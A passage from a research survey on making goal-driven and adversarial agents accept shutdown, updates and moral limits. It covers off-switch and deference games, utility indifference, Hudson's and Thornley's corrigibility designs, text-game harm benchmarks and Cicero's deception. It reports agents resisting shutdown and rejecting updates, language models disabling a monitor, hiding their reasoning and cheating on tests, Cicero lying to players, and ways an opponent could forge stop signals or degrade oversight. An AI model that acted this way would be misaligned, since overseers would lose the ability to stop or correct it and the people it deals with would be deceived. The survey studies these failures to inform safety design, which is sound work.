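The second case is awkward for designers who write the scope into the definition of a win. Their agent has no wish to attack the wrong server, but it loses nothing by trying, so it has no reason to check first unless it could use the answer to choose a better target. **To have a reason to ask, it must count a mistake as worse than standing down.**

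Even then, the agent asks only if it realises it might be wrong. A defender could exploit this by planting false records that make an outsider's server look like part of the test. An agent that fully believed the records would attack without asking.

### A defender that can ask for help

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models a contest between an adversary and a defender that can defer to a human. The defender might be a program that guards a network. Each side has two ordinary moves, and the defender doesn't know the exact payoff of each combination. The defender's third move is to ask a human who knows the payoffs and has seen the adversary's move. The human picks the better reply with probability p and the worse one otherwise. The adversary knows the payoffs but doesn't know that a human is advising the defender.

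Their theorem compares asking with each move the defender could make alone. Asking helps when that move would have been wrong and the human corrects it, and hurts when the move would have been right and the human overrules it. The defender has a reason to ask if the expected gains outweigh the expected losses for both moves, given its beliefs about the payoffs and the adversary. If it sees a 70% chance that one move is better by a point and a 30% chance that the other is, it should ask when p, the probability that the human chooses correctly, is above 0.7, the same threshold as in the off-switch game.

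Dable-Heath and colleagues draw three corollaries:

- If the human is fully reliable (p = 1), the defender asks whenever it has some doubt about the relevant payoffs.
- If the human chooses at random (p = ½), asking is never better than acting alone. At best it is equally good, when the defender is as unsure as it can be.
- If the human always picks the worse reply (p = 0), the defender never asks.

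A defender with a fixed objective and no doubt about the payoffs could still have a reason to ask a human for help. If an adversary attacks one of two servers at random and the defender can protect only one, the defender will choose the right server half the time on its own, but every time if it asks a reliable human who has seen the attack. But it is asking for information about the opponent rather than for permission, and it would stop asking if it could see the attack itself.

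The model leaves out an adversary that knows about the human. Such an adversary would have a reason to deceive the human or flood them with false alarms. As the human's advice got worse, p would fall. If it fell below the threshold, the defender would stop asking, so the adversary could remove the oversight without tampering with the defender itself.

Dable-Heath and colleagues also recognise that an agent that asks before every move is hardly autonomous, and they leave the design of one that asks only in critical cases to later work. They expect agents to defer less in realistic settings with many possible moves and several adversaries, because there the agent learns less from the human's answer.

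### Several agents under one supervisor

Agents that would each defer when acting alone may not defer when acting together. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two agents each control an advertising campaign and can launch it, scrap it, or ask a marketing manager. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other campaign to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them, and the profit is 40% of what the first would have made alone plus 60% of what the second would have made alone.

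If the other campaign is off, each agent prefers to ask, because it expects 0.49 from asking and 0.48 from launching. But if the other agent launches, an agent that asks risks having the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent that asks expects to lose money. The first agent then expects −0.18 from asking and −0.10 from launching, so it launches. The second agent reasons similarly, and the only stable outcome without random choices is that both launch and the manager decides nothing.

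These agents are not rivals, since both receive the firm's profit. They disagree only about which campaign will make money.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that deference carries over from single agents to groups if the value of acting together is exactly the sum of the separate values. Even a small departure from this can make an agent stop deferring. With σ and β at 1, an agent that expects its action to be worth 0.4 defers. If acting alongside a second agent adds a bonus of 0.15, the action is worth 0.55, which is above the 0.5 limit for deference, so the agent no longer defers when the second agent acts. Two attack agents could easily have such a bonus, for instance if one finds passwords that the other can use.

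### Compensating the agent for a stop

Doubt is an unreliable basis for restraining an agent that knows what it wants. Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed and Soares and colleagues analysed, works on an agent with no doubt at all. It pays the agent for what a shutdown would cost it. The agent's utility is

- U_N if nobody presses the button
- U_S + f if somebody does

where U_N is the normal objective, U_S rewards shutting down, and f is the compensation. The designer sets f to the difference between what the agent would have expected by carrying on and what it expects after the press.

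The attack agent wins 60% of the time if it keeps running. Without compensation, it should guard the button, because guarding cuts the chance of a shutdown from 50% to 10%. With compensation, the agent values being shut down and continuing to run equally, at 0.6, so the probability of a press no longer matters. If guarding the button takes time and lowers the chance of winning to 50%, the compensated agent leaves the button alone.

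Under this approach, the agent keeps its whole objective until someone presses the stop button, but it has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose the stop signal travels over a connection that slows the attack down, and cutting the connection would raise the chance of winning from 60% to 61%. The agent would cut it to improve its odds, not to escape its supervisor. It places no value on being stoppable, so even a tiny advantage is reason enough.

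The wrong compensation formula can also give the agent a reason to get the button pressed. If the compensation is the average score of the runs in which nobody presses the button, the agent could arrange for someone to press it whenever the attack is failing. Every run without a press would then be a win, so the compensation would rise to 1, and the agent would expect a score of 1 while still capturing the flag only 60% of the time. Basing the compensation on what would have happened in the same situation without a press removes this incentive.

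A defender could exploit the agent's indifference. The agent gives up nothing to stop anyone from pressing the button, so a company that got hold of it could end the attack without losing anything.

### Holtman's safety layer

Holtman's safety layer builds on utility indifference. It adds a balancing term to the agent's utility function to cancel what the agent would gain or lose from an update to its goal. In his simulated car factory, a button press lowers the agent's best earnings from 2 points per car to 1. With a term that restores the missing point, the agent scores the same whenever the press comes, so lobbying to delay it would only waste production.

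The layer preserves the agent's ability to pursue its current goal but removes its interest in what the next goal will be. Holtman also argues that his agents have an incentive to protect key parts of the layer, which simple indifference does not provide. His proof covers what he calls non-hostile universes, and he warns that a hostile one may contain forces strong enough to break the safety features. An agent with an adversarial objective always has an opponent, so it may well operate in conditions the proof does not cover.

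Hudson raises a different objection, that the method has problems when the agent's model of the world includes the agent itself and the signals that stop it. An agent whose job is to explore computer networks might well come across its own control system.

### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson tries to turn almost any goal into one that accepts updates, including shutdown, without lowering performance. The method has four steps:

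1. Give the agent a free way to refuse any update. It then has no reason to pay for another way of preventing one.
2. Score each plan by what the original goal would expect if the agent refused all updates, whether or not it actually refuses them.
3. Add a small bonus, δ (delta), for accepting updates.
4. Pay the score when the agent chooses its action, before the action takes effect, and make the agent care only about that payment.

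The last step makes the agent myopic, meaning it ignores later rewards. It still plans ahead, because the score includes a prediction of the long-run result. But nothing the agent does after choosing can raise the score, so it gains nothing by tampering with its goal or the scoring system.

This example applies the method to the attack agent, using invented numbers. A direct attack succeeds 60% of the time if nobody stops it, and there is a 50% chance of a stop request that would end the attack. The agent could first disable the stop signal, but the delay would lower its chance of success to 50%. The bonus is 0.05.

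| Plan | Value under the original goal | Score after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Attack directly, refuse a stop | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Attack directly, accept a stop | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Disable the signal first, refuse a stop | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Disable the signal first, accept a stop | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The original agent attacks directly and refuses to stop. If its makers removed the option to refuse, it would disable the signal, since 0.50 is more than 0.30. The transformed agent also attacks directly but accepts a stop. It gets the bonus even if no one asks it to stop, so it has no reason to provoke a request.

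Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that it performs as well as the old one until someone requests an update. No other corrigible goal does better by the original goal's standards. The agent also accepts interruptions in the middle of an action, which matters if the action is dangerous.

The proofs assume that the original goal places no value on its own survival. The performance results also assume that an action has the same effects whatever goal the agent has. That assumption fails if other people respond to the agent's goal. Hudson expects such failures to help, because people should be more willing to cooperate with a corrigible agent. In a contest, they seem likely to hurt, because a defender who knows that the agent obeys stop requests has a reason to forge one, and the performance guarantee ends with the first request. A forged update could also replace the agent's goal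 instead of shutting it down. The agent may still resist updates from outside the designated channels, so its protection against forgery depends largely on how well its makers secure those channels.

The method has two gaps even when there is no opponent. First, if blocking updates carries no penalty for the agent, the method gives it no reason to allow them, so Hudson advises developers to ensure that interference carries at least a small penalty. Second, if cutting the stop connection raises the chance of winning to 61%, the transformed agent cuts it, just as the compensated agent did. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent a shutdown as an unintended side effect and suggests adding incentives for caution. An extension of the method deters the agent from creating other agents that would resist updates, but it assumes that someone can list the actions that would create such agents.

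### What the transformed agents did

Hudson trained small neural networks as agents that had to reach a target on a grid. To get there, an agent had to cross a tile that triggered a shutdown request 90% of the time, unless the agent first pressed a button to disable the tile. A second tile shut the agent down through a channel its makers had not designated, and the agent was supposed to disable that one.

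Where the designated tile was active, transformed agents accepted a shutdown in 89% of runs in one layout and 92% in another, about as often as the tile sent a request. No other kind of agent accepted in more than 10% of runs, even with a large reward for shutting down. Agents that could not refuse pressed the button for the designated tile in 63% of runs in the first layout and 80% in the second. When no designated request could arrive, transformed agents always reached the target, so they had kept their objective.

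A second experiment tested how agents respond to a change of goal. Agents earned points for picking any fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that made them avoid unripe fruit. Standard agents rejected the update about 95% of the time. Where fruit was plentiful, agents that could not reject it mostly avoided the supervised fruit, picking about 0.3 pieces per run compared with nearly 8 for standard agents. Transformed agents ignored supervision when picking fruit and accepted the update in 95% to 98% of runs. A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well where fruit was plentiful, but acceptance fell to 74% where it was scarce.

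The remaining experiment used three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Hudson gave them coding problems whose tests they could pass only by cheating, and told them to cheat. A monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it detected the cheating. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time on average. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%, while cheating rose slightly, from 87% to 92%.

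The models kept pursuing the assigned objective and stopped interfering with oversight. But their prompt included an instruction to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor". This shows they can follow that instruction, which is much weaker evidence than a trained disposition would be. Hudson suggests building the transformation into training as the next test.

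### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley's shutdown theorem applies when an agent prefers staying on to shutting down, or the reverse. He proposes training agents that have neither preference. Such an agent has preferences only between runs that last the same time before it shuts down. The attack agent would prefer whichever of two ten-hour runs is more likely to capture the flag, but it would have no preference between a ten-hour run and a one-hour run, whatever happens in them.

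An agent can lack a preference between two runs without being indifferent between them. Suppose it were indifferent between capturing five files in a one-hour run and capturing five in a two-hour run. Since it prefers six files to five in a two-hour run, it would have to prefer six files in two hours to five in one hour, which would give it a reason to prolong its run. To avoid this, Thornley wants the agent to have no preference between the two runs even if one of them yields an extra file.

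The agent decides whether to guard its off switch by comparing the two options separately for each run length. In runs that end early, it captures nothing either way. In runs that continue, it has a 60% chance of capture if it leaves the switch alone and 50% if it guards it, because guarding takes time. The agent therefore leaves the switch alone, since doing so is never worse and sometimes better. As with Hudson's method, this result depends on guarding the switch having some downside.

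Thornley and colleagues trained agents on small grids where they could collect coins and press a button to delay their shutdown. The reward for a run shrank each time the agent repeated the same run length, so always choosing long runs earned less than varying the length. The agents learned to choose between lengths more or less at random, but still collected coins effectively within each length. The design can therefore preserve an agent's objective in a simple setting.

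Thorstad objects that designs for solving the shutdown problem carry a high safety tax. He wants researchers to find out how common resistance to shutdown is, and what causes it, before deciding whether to accept that tax. Hudson agrees that having the agent compare only runs of equal length can reduce performance, and adds that it doesn't ensure corrigibility, because the agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. If a command fails once in a million times, the agent might put real effort into preparing for that case.

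This drawback is easier to see when the agent has an opponent to defeat. If a run counts as over whenever the agent goes offline, for any reason, the agent won't give up anything to stay online, whatever the threat. It won't spend a minute avoiding a trap that would crash it, and it won't renew the lease on the machine it runs on. The defender in a security test could exploit this by attacking the agent's computer, because the agent treats being knocked out by an opponent the same as being stopped by a supervisor. The training results don't measure this drawback, because a coin-collecting agent on a grid has no opponent trying to crash it.

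### Nayebi's ranked values

Nayebi ranks the task last among five aims and enforces the ranking with weights. Suppose the task scores between −1 and 1, and the smallest harmful impact scores −0.1. Weights of 34 for deference, 23 for keeping the off switch usable, 22 for truthfulness, 21 for avoiding irreversible effects and 1 for the task would satisfy his conditions. The agent scores +1 on deference if it waits for approval, and −1 if it acts without approval or shuts itself down. Acting without approval lowers its total by 68 points compared with waiting, and the best possible task result can make up only 2 of them.

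Unlike the compensated agent, this one has a strong reason to keep its off switch working, so it would not cut the connection for an extra 1% chance of winning. But the weights, like a penalty, have to grow with the reward for winning. If the reward were 100 times as large, the agent could win back 200 points through the task and might stop deferring.

The agent loses speed by waiting for approval. Nayebi proves that in a single decision it always waits if it can. It pursues the task as well as the higher aims allow, but in a long attack it would have to ask at every step. An opponent could use the delay to repair its defences, or might halt the attack by cutting the agent's link to its supervisor or keeping the supervisor busy.

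Deference doesn't guarantee good results either. Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent can still do harm on average, for example if the human approves harmful plans. He can guarantee a benefit only by assuming that the human always switches the agent off when continuing looks worse than stopping.

In practice, an agent would have to learn these five scores and would do so imperfectly. Nayebi bounds the probability of a violation by a constant times the total error. For the weights above, the constant is about 11, so a total error of 0.001 allows violations in up to about 1.1% of decisions. Wider gaps between the weights would lower the constant.

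His guarantee for longer tasks is much harder to use. It depends on γ (gamma), the value the agent places on a reward one step from now as a fraction of the value of the same reward now. The theorem requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weighted aims. The smallest margin is less than the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times the fourth weight, so γ must be below 1/9. An agent like that values a win two steps away at less than 1.3% of a win now, which makes it a poor planner. A more patient agent with the same five aims might still behave well, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

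In a 2026 version, Nayebi also penalises the agent for changing its own values or getting a human to change them. This should discourage manipulation, but it may also discourage the agent from reporting flaws in its values. If it reported one, its supervisor would probably correct the flaw, and the agent could be penalised for causing the change. Its truthfulness score covers only what it says, so it could avoid the penalty by saying nothing.

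An opponent that broke into the agent could rewrite its values entirely. Nayebi proves that no program can tell, for every possible rewritten agent, whether the agent will ever break these rules. He imagines an agent that misbehaves only if some other program eventually finishes running. A perfect checker would have to predict whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible. A checker can still test a limited number of steps efficiently, so a security firm could verify its agent for the length of an exercise but not indefinitely.

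### Making corrigibility the only goal

In 2024, Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent whose only goal is to be corrigible to a particular person or group. It would still attack a server if its supervisor asked it to, because Harms counts helping with such requests as part of corrigibility, but it would want the flag only because the supervisor does.

Harms would make corrigibility the agent's only goal because a second goal would compete with it. An agent that also wanted to win would have a reason to weaken its corrigibility whenever that would help it win. Harms hopes that even an imperfect version of the single-goal agent would want its makers to find and fix its faults, and so would become more corrigible over time. It should also maintain its off switch without needing a separate rule.

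This design replaces the adversarial objective, even though the agent may behave the same way during an attack. If the supervisor loses interest in the flag, the agent no longer has any reason to capture it. The design avoids the conflict between winning and accepting restraint by giving up the fixed objective.

This design also makes the supervisor's identity the main point of attack, because any instruction from the supervisor can set a new task. A defender who impersonated the supervisor could order the agent to hand over everything it had found, or to attack the firm that sent it. With the other designs, an opponent has to reach a button or an update channel.

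## Simulations: game-playing agents trained with moral limits

In a simulated game, researchers can count an agent's points and the harm it does, with and without a restraint. Most of the games in this section reward points rather than the defeat of an opponent, so they are better evidence of whether a fixed objective survives a restraint than of whether an adversarial objective does.

### A moral judge for text adventures

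Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, built a test from 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s. The player types commands such as "open door", reads what happens, and earns points for solving puzzles. The points are a poor guide to morality. In one scene the player earns points for gruesomely killing a lizard, and in another the player earns nothing for helping an old man. In expert walkthroughs of the games, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

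Annotators spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and gave each harmful act a severity from 1 to 3. Murder counts as 3, theft as 2 and attempted theft as 1. An agent's harm score is the total severity of the harm it does to others in one run. The labels were meant only for scoring, so the main version of the restraint needed another source of moral knowledge.

It works like this:

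1. A small language model proposes commands that make sense in the current scene.
2. A second network, trained by trial and error on the game's points, estimates how many points each command will eventually lead to.
3. A third model, trained on everyday moral judgements, reads each command as a sentence, such as "I steal the key", and scores how wrong it sounds.
4. If that score is above a threshold, the system subtracts 10 from the command's estimated value.
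5. The agent chooses by the adjusted values.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that stealing a key is worth 4 and searching the room is worth 2.5. The agent would steal the key, but the judge lowers the value of the theft to −6, so the agent searches the room instead. The subtraction is formally a penalty, but so large compared with the points at stake that Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as effectively a ban. They also tried a milder version, which took 0.5 off the agent's reward after each immoral act and let it learn from the loss. They ran both versions with the learned judge and with the annotators' own labels, which ensured that no labelled harm was missed.

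| Agent | Harm score per run | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Lower reward, learned judge | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Ban, learned judge | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Lower reward, annotators' labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Ban, annotators' labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

The ban with the learned judge reduced harm by 39% and lowered the agent's score by about 1%. Hendrycks and colleagues also give the reduction in harm as 64%, which doesn't match their own averages. Harm fell in 22 of the 25 games, but two of them, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half the total reduction.

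With the annotators' labels, the ban removed 96% of the harm while lowering the score by about 4%. So the main obstacle in these games was recognising harm, and the objective was a much smaller one. The learned judge was right only 63.4% of the time on a hard test of everyday morality.

When both used the annotators' labels, the lower reward left about ten times as much harm as the ban, as we would expect from the theory of penalties. But the lower reward can take an act's consequences into account, an advantage that Hendrycks and colleagues point out. The learned judge evaluates only the command, and "I press the button" sounds harmless even if the button floods a room with people in it.

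The ban also reduced harm at every stage of training. The judge had already been trained elsewhere to recognize immoral actions, so the agent didn't have to commit murder in the game to learn that it was wrong. An attack agent that practises on real networks would also need to avoid harmful actions without first trying them.

The near-zero loss in performance is weak evidence that an agent can accept restraint and keep its objective, because all of these agents played badly. None earned even 4% of the available points. The human walkthroughs contain few unnecessary immoral actions and still have a harm score of 14.12, which suggests that finishing some of these games requires harm. An agent good enough to get that far would eventually have to choose between obeying the ban and advancing, and these agents rarely faced that choice.

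People also disagree about the labels. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022), crowd workers judged the same kinds of actions in context. They agreed with the annotators 67% of the time on whether an act was good or bad, but only 24% of the time on the full label, which also covers who was affected and how severely.

### MACHIAVELLI and the price in points

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan et al., 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a larger test made up of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes, in which the player picks each action from a menu. Labels record whether an action involves wrongs such as deception, killing or stealing, whether it makes other characters worse off, and how much power it gives the player. Pan and colleagues gave their agent an artificial conscience that lowers the estimated value of harmful actions during training, much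 as in Jiminy Cricket.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained agents with and without that conscience on ten of the games. They also tested a method that restrains an agent after training. Classifiers that have learned to spot a particular wrong, such as killing, assign their own probabilities to the options on the menu. The system then mixes these with the probabilities of an agent trained only to score:

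π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a)

In this formula, π(a) is the chance that the restrained agent takes action a, and α is the strength of the restraint, not a measure of empathy.

In the results, points are a percentage of the maximum, and the scores for violations and power are scaled so that random play gets 100.

| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
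| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained only for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Mixing, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Mixing, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |

Training for points made the agent commit considerably more violations than an agent playing at random. Adding the conscience reduced its violations by about 35% and its points by about 7%. This is a good trade-off, although the agent still committed slightly more violations than one playing at random.

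Mixing lowered the agent's score much more. At half strength the agent earned 47% fewer points, and at full strength it scored no better than an agent choosing at random. Full strength in effect deletes the agent's objective, because with α at 1 the formula gives no weight to the agent's estimates of what would earn points.

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method produces more ethical behaviour than the conscience. It does reduce total violations, from 106 to 100, but it also loses nearly half the score. The comparison is a little unfair to the method, because each mixed agent was avoiding only one kind of wrong and the table averages over all of them. Mixing could reduce the targeted wrong by far more. With α at 1, agents steered away from killing had a killing score of 50, compared with 102 for the conscience and 162 for the unrestrained agent.

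The formula partly explains the loss in performance. Suppose the unrestrained agent would kill a guard with probability 80%, and the classifier's probability for that option is 10%. With α at 0.5, the mixed agent kills the guard 45% of the time. It has lost much of its ability to choose the winning move, but it still often does the harm. A ban would exclude only that option and let the agent choose among the rest by points.

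Agents that were steered away from killing and physical harm tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the games often offer a milder wrong as the alternative to a serious one. This is a small version of the nearest unblocked strategy, although here the games' writers had supplied the substitute. In many cases a lie is better than a killing, but a designer who measured only killings would not notice the added deception.

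Mujtaba and colleagues also ran the method in reverse, steering agents trained with the conscience towards violations. Deception, killing and intended harm rose close to the levels of the agent trained without one. They present this flexibility as useful in case the original restraint was a mistake. It also shows that anyone who controls how the agent's choices are mixed can undo the restraint it learned in training.

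### Language models in the same games

Mujtaba and colleagues also tried a language model, LLaMA 2 7B, with and without an instruction to behave ethically. The instruction reduced its violations from 104 to 97 and its points from 12.8 to 12.4. But random play earns 12.0 points, so even without the instruction the model did only slightly better than chance and had little performance to lose.

Stronger models came closer to playing the games properly. In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) ran language models on the 25 Infocom adventures from Jiminy Cricket, with up to 500 steps per game. They prompted each model to finish the game and gave it no moral instructions. In one version, they also gave the models the official hint booklets. They measured progress by the share of essential puzzles and milestones reached, rather than by the game's points.

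| Model, with hints | Progress | Games finished | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 5 | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68.0% | 4 | 22.1 |
| Grok 4 | 61.4% | 3 | 31.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6% | 3 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 60.4% | 3 | 17.2 |

These models have since been overtaken, but comparing them is still informative. Grok 4 and o3 made almost the same progress and finished the same number of games, but Grok 4 did nearly twice as much harm. o3 made only half as much progress without hints as with them, yet did slightly more harm, at 18.7. Both results suggest that harm is not simply a consequence of getting further in these games.

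Longer runs show the same pattern. When Phan and colleagues let GPT-5 continue with hints from 500 to 800 steps, its progress rose from 70.0% to 74.7% and its harm score from 21.8 to 34.7. The last 300 steps added nearly nine times as much harm per point of progress as the first 500. Without hints, Gemini 2.5 Pro's harm score more than doubled, from 15.9 to 39.8, while its progress rose by about two points. Much of this harm evidently did little to advance the objective, so a restraint could have prevented it with little loss of progress.

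Nobody added a restraint in this experiment, however, so it gives a baseline but doesn't show what the models would have lost with one. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, now uses the TextQuests harm score and MACHIAVELLI as two of the six tests in a public risk index. According to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average at release, scoring 33.6 on a scale where 0 is safest. The other four tests cover areas such as overconfidence and dangerous biology, so the average is a weak measure of conduct in games.

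### Agents that dislike unequal results

A moral judge marks certain acts as wrong. Researchers have also tried to restrain agents by making them care how others are doing. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took a formula from economics and used it to train groups of five agents. An agent with payoff r, in a group of N agents, learns from

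r − α ÷ (N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − r, 0) − β ÷ (N − 1) × Σ max(r − rⱼ, 0)

where rⱼ is the payoff of another agent j. The first deduction grows when others are ahead and works like envy. The second grows when the agent itself is ahead and works like guilt. The best settings that Hughes and colleagues found were 5 for α and 0.05 for β. In the games themselves, they applied the formula to a running record of recent rewards, because agents collect their rewards at different times.

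Cleanup and Harvest both reward agents for collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples regrow only where other apples remain nearby, so picking too many can empty a patch permanently. In both games, an agent can also fine another, which lowers its own reward by 1 and the other's by 50.

Ordinary selfish agents did badly as a group in both games. Guilt solved the problem in Cleanup when all five agents had it. Two of them regularly cleaned the water, and the group collected many more apples. Envy made no difference in Cleanup but worked better than guilt in Harvest, where fines from even one envious agent could stop the others from picking too much.

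Envious agents police others because fining a richer agent closes the gap. Suppose one agent has ten apples, the other four have two each, and α is 5. An envious agent with two apples scores 2 − (5 ÷ 4) × 8 = −8. If it fines the leader, it loses one apple and the leader loses 50, which leaves them with 1 and −40. The other three agents are now ahead of it by one apple each, so its score rises to 1 − (5 ÷ 4) × 3 = −2.75 even though it has fewer apples.

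This kind of restraint has drawbacks. In Harvest, the group lost huge amounts to fines. Hughes and colleagues also tested envious agents in a simpler game, where an agent would destroy a richer neighbour's apples even though it gained nothing by doing so. Envy is therefore risky to train into an agent that faces opponents, because the agent behaves spitefully whenever it is behind. Guilt has the opposite weakness, as guilty agents were easy to exploit unless the whole group shared the motive.

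Neither game requires one side to lose. In a two-player zero-sum game where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the formula with α at 5 and β at 0.05 makes a win worth 0.9 to the agent and a loss −11. The agent still prefers winning to drawing and drawing to losing, so it keeps its objective. If the game has no draws, it plays exactly as a selfish agent would. If draws are possible, it accepts a guaranteed draw unless it has more than a 92% chance of winning. The formula therefore makes the agent more cautious, mostly because of the large penalty for being behind, but no more considerate of its opponent.

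### Agents that imagine the other's position

The inequity formula requires each agent to see the others' rewards. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, designed an agent that estimates them instead. It simulates a state in which it has swapped places with the other agent, estimates the value of being there, and combines that with the value it expects for itself. So if being hit is bad for the agent, it treats being hit as bad for others too.

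In an earlier paper, *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an agent learned which actions were good for a second agent without ever receiving the second agent's reward. The second agent did almost as well as when the first could read its reward directly. The first agent's reward fell, but the paper describes this as acceptable because helping the second agent was the more important goal.

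Swapping places works best for outcomes that are bad for almost anyone, such as injury. It helps less with the contest itself. An attack agent that imagines being the defender learns that the defender would rather not lose, which was already clear from the rules. Moderate concern about that loss wouldn't change how the agent plays a zero-sum game. The method might still lead the agent to avoid extra damage that both sides would dislike. Bussmann and colleagues say that extending the method to complex environments is non-trivial.

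Trained concern can also depend on how the opponent behaves. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language models in repeated games where the ethical choice could lower their payoff or threaten their survival. None was consistently moral when ethics conflicted with self-interest. GPT-4o-mini did best, and Qwen-3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-R1 did worst. Immoral choices were especially common in the prisoner's dilemma and against opponents who behaved badly themselves. People show a similar pattern in bargaining games, but restraint measured against a polite opponent may still overstate how much the same model will show against a ruthless one.

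### Cicero and honest negotiation

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Agreements are not binding, and good players often break them. In 2022, Meta's Fundamental AI Research Diplomacy Team described the agent Cicero in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning*. Over 40 games in an online league, Cicero's average score was more than twice that of its human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

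Meta wanted Cicero to win and also to be largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. It built the honesty into how Cicero writes messages:

1. A planning system predicts what the other players will do and chooses moves for Cicero that score well without straying too far from how people play.
2. The planner passes Cicero's intended moves, along with moves it would like the other player to make, to a language model.
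3. The language model writes a message that fits those moves. It learned to do this from human games, with each message matched to the moves its sender seemed to be planning.
4. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or give away too much.
5. After each exchange, the planner works out the moves again.

Cicero therefore tells other players what it currently intends to do. But nothing in Step 5 makes the planner keep a promise once it finds a better move. If Cicero promises on Monday to leave a border alone, it may intend to do so, but it will attack on Tuesday if it finds that an attack would score higher.

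In *AI deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) describe several cases from Cicero's game records that they regard as deceptive. In one game, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea, then told England it would help defend the same area. In another, its server went down for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

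The broken promises fit the gap in step 5. Park and colleagues argue that honest commitment requires both intending to keep a promise when making it and acting on it later, and that Meta's method covered only the first. The North Sea case is more damaging because Cicero had apparently made its plan with Germany before it reassured England. Cicero's claim about a girlfriend is a different sort of failure. It was unrelated to any move, so a check against planned moves couldn't catch it, and the language model had learned from people who could say such things truthfully.

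Meta responded to press coverage of the paper by saying that Cicero was purely a research project, that its models were trained solely to play Diplomacy, and that the company had no plans to use the work in its products. This addresses concerns about deployment but doesn't contradict what Park and colleagues found in the records.

We can't judge Cicero's overall honesty from a few bad cases. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen further games for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* and found that Cicero consistently beat human players even though it was worse than they were at deception and persuasion. This suggests that an agent with strong enough tactics can lie less than its opponents and still win. But the league matched Cicero against people, not against a version of itself that was free to lie, so its results can't show how many points Cicero lost by being honest.

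### Arkin's ethical governor and adaptor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed restraints for an agent whose objective is to destroy enemy targets. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009), Arkin, Ulam and Duncan placed a separate component, the governor, between a simulated armed drone's decision to fire and its weapons. The governor can allow, adjust or veto actions that the rest of the system generates, but it can't choose targets.

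The governor first checks the proposed strike against coded versions of the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The strike must not violate any prohibition, and at least one rule must require it, so the default is to hold fire. The governor then searches for a combination of weapon, aiming point and release position that would destroy the target with acceptable harm to civilians, given the target's military importance. If no combination meets these conditions, the drone doesn't fire.

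One simulated scenario follows a real case from 2006, when a US drone filmed a large group of Taliban fighters at a cemetery in Afghanistan. In the simulation, the drone finds the fighters and has the weapons to kill them, but the governor vetoes the strike because a rule protects cemeteries. The drone keeps its objective and can still attack permitted targets elsewhere.

The governor acts before a strike, using predictions. Arkin and Ulam's *An Ethical Adaptor* (2009) adds a response for when those predictions are wrong. After each strike, the adaptor compares the actual harm to civilians with the estimate. If the harm is worse than estimated, it raises a number that represents guilt. Each class of weapon has a threshold, and once guilt passes it, the drone loses that class for the rest of the mission. At the highest level of guilt, the drone has no weapons left. Guilt can't fall until people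 review the mission afterwards.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that bombs have a threshold of 20 and missiles a threshold of 50. A strike that should have harmed no civilians kills two and adds 30 to the drone's running total. The drone can no longer drop bombs but can still fire missiles. A second such mistake would raise the total to 60 and rule out missiles as well. These restrictions don't depend on a supervisor, and a target's value can't override them.

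But the adaptor adds guilt only when the harm exceeds the estimate. If the governor allowed a strike that was estimated to kill ten civilians, and ten died, guilt would not change. A system that habitually overestimates harm would never accumulate any guilt. An opponent could also exploit both components, by gathering in cemeteries or by bringing civilians into the blast area after the drone has made its estimate.

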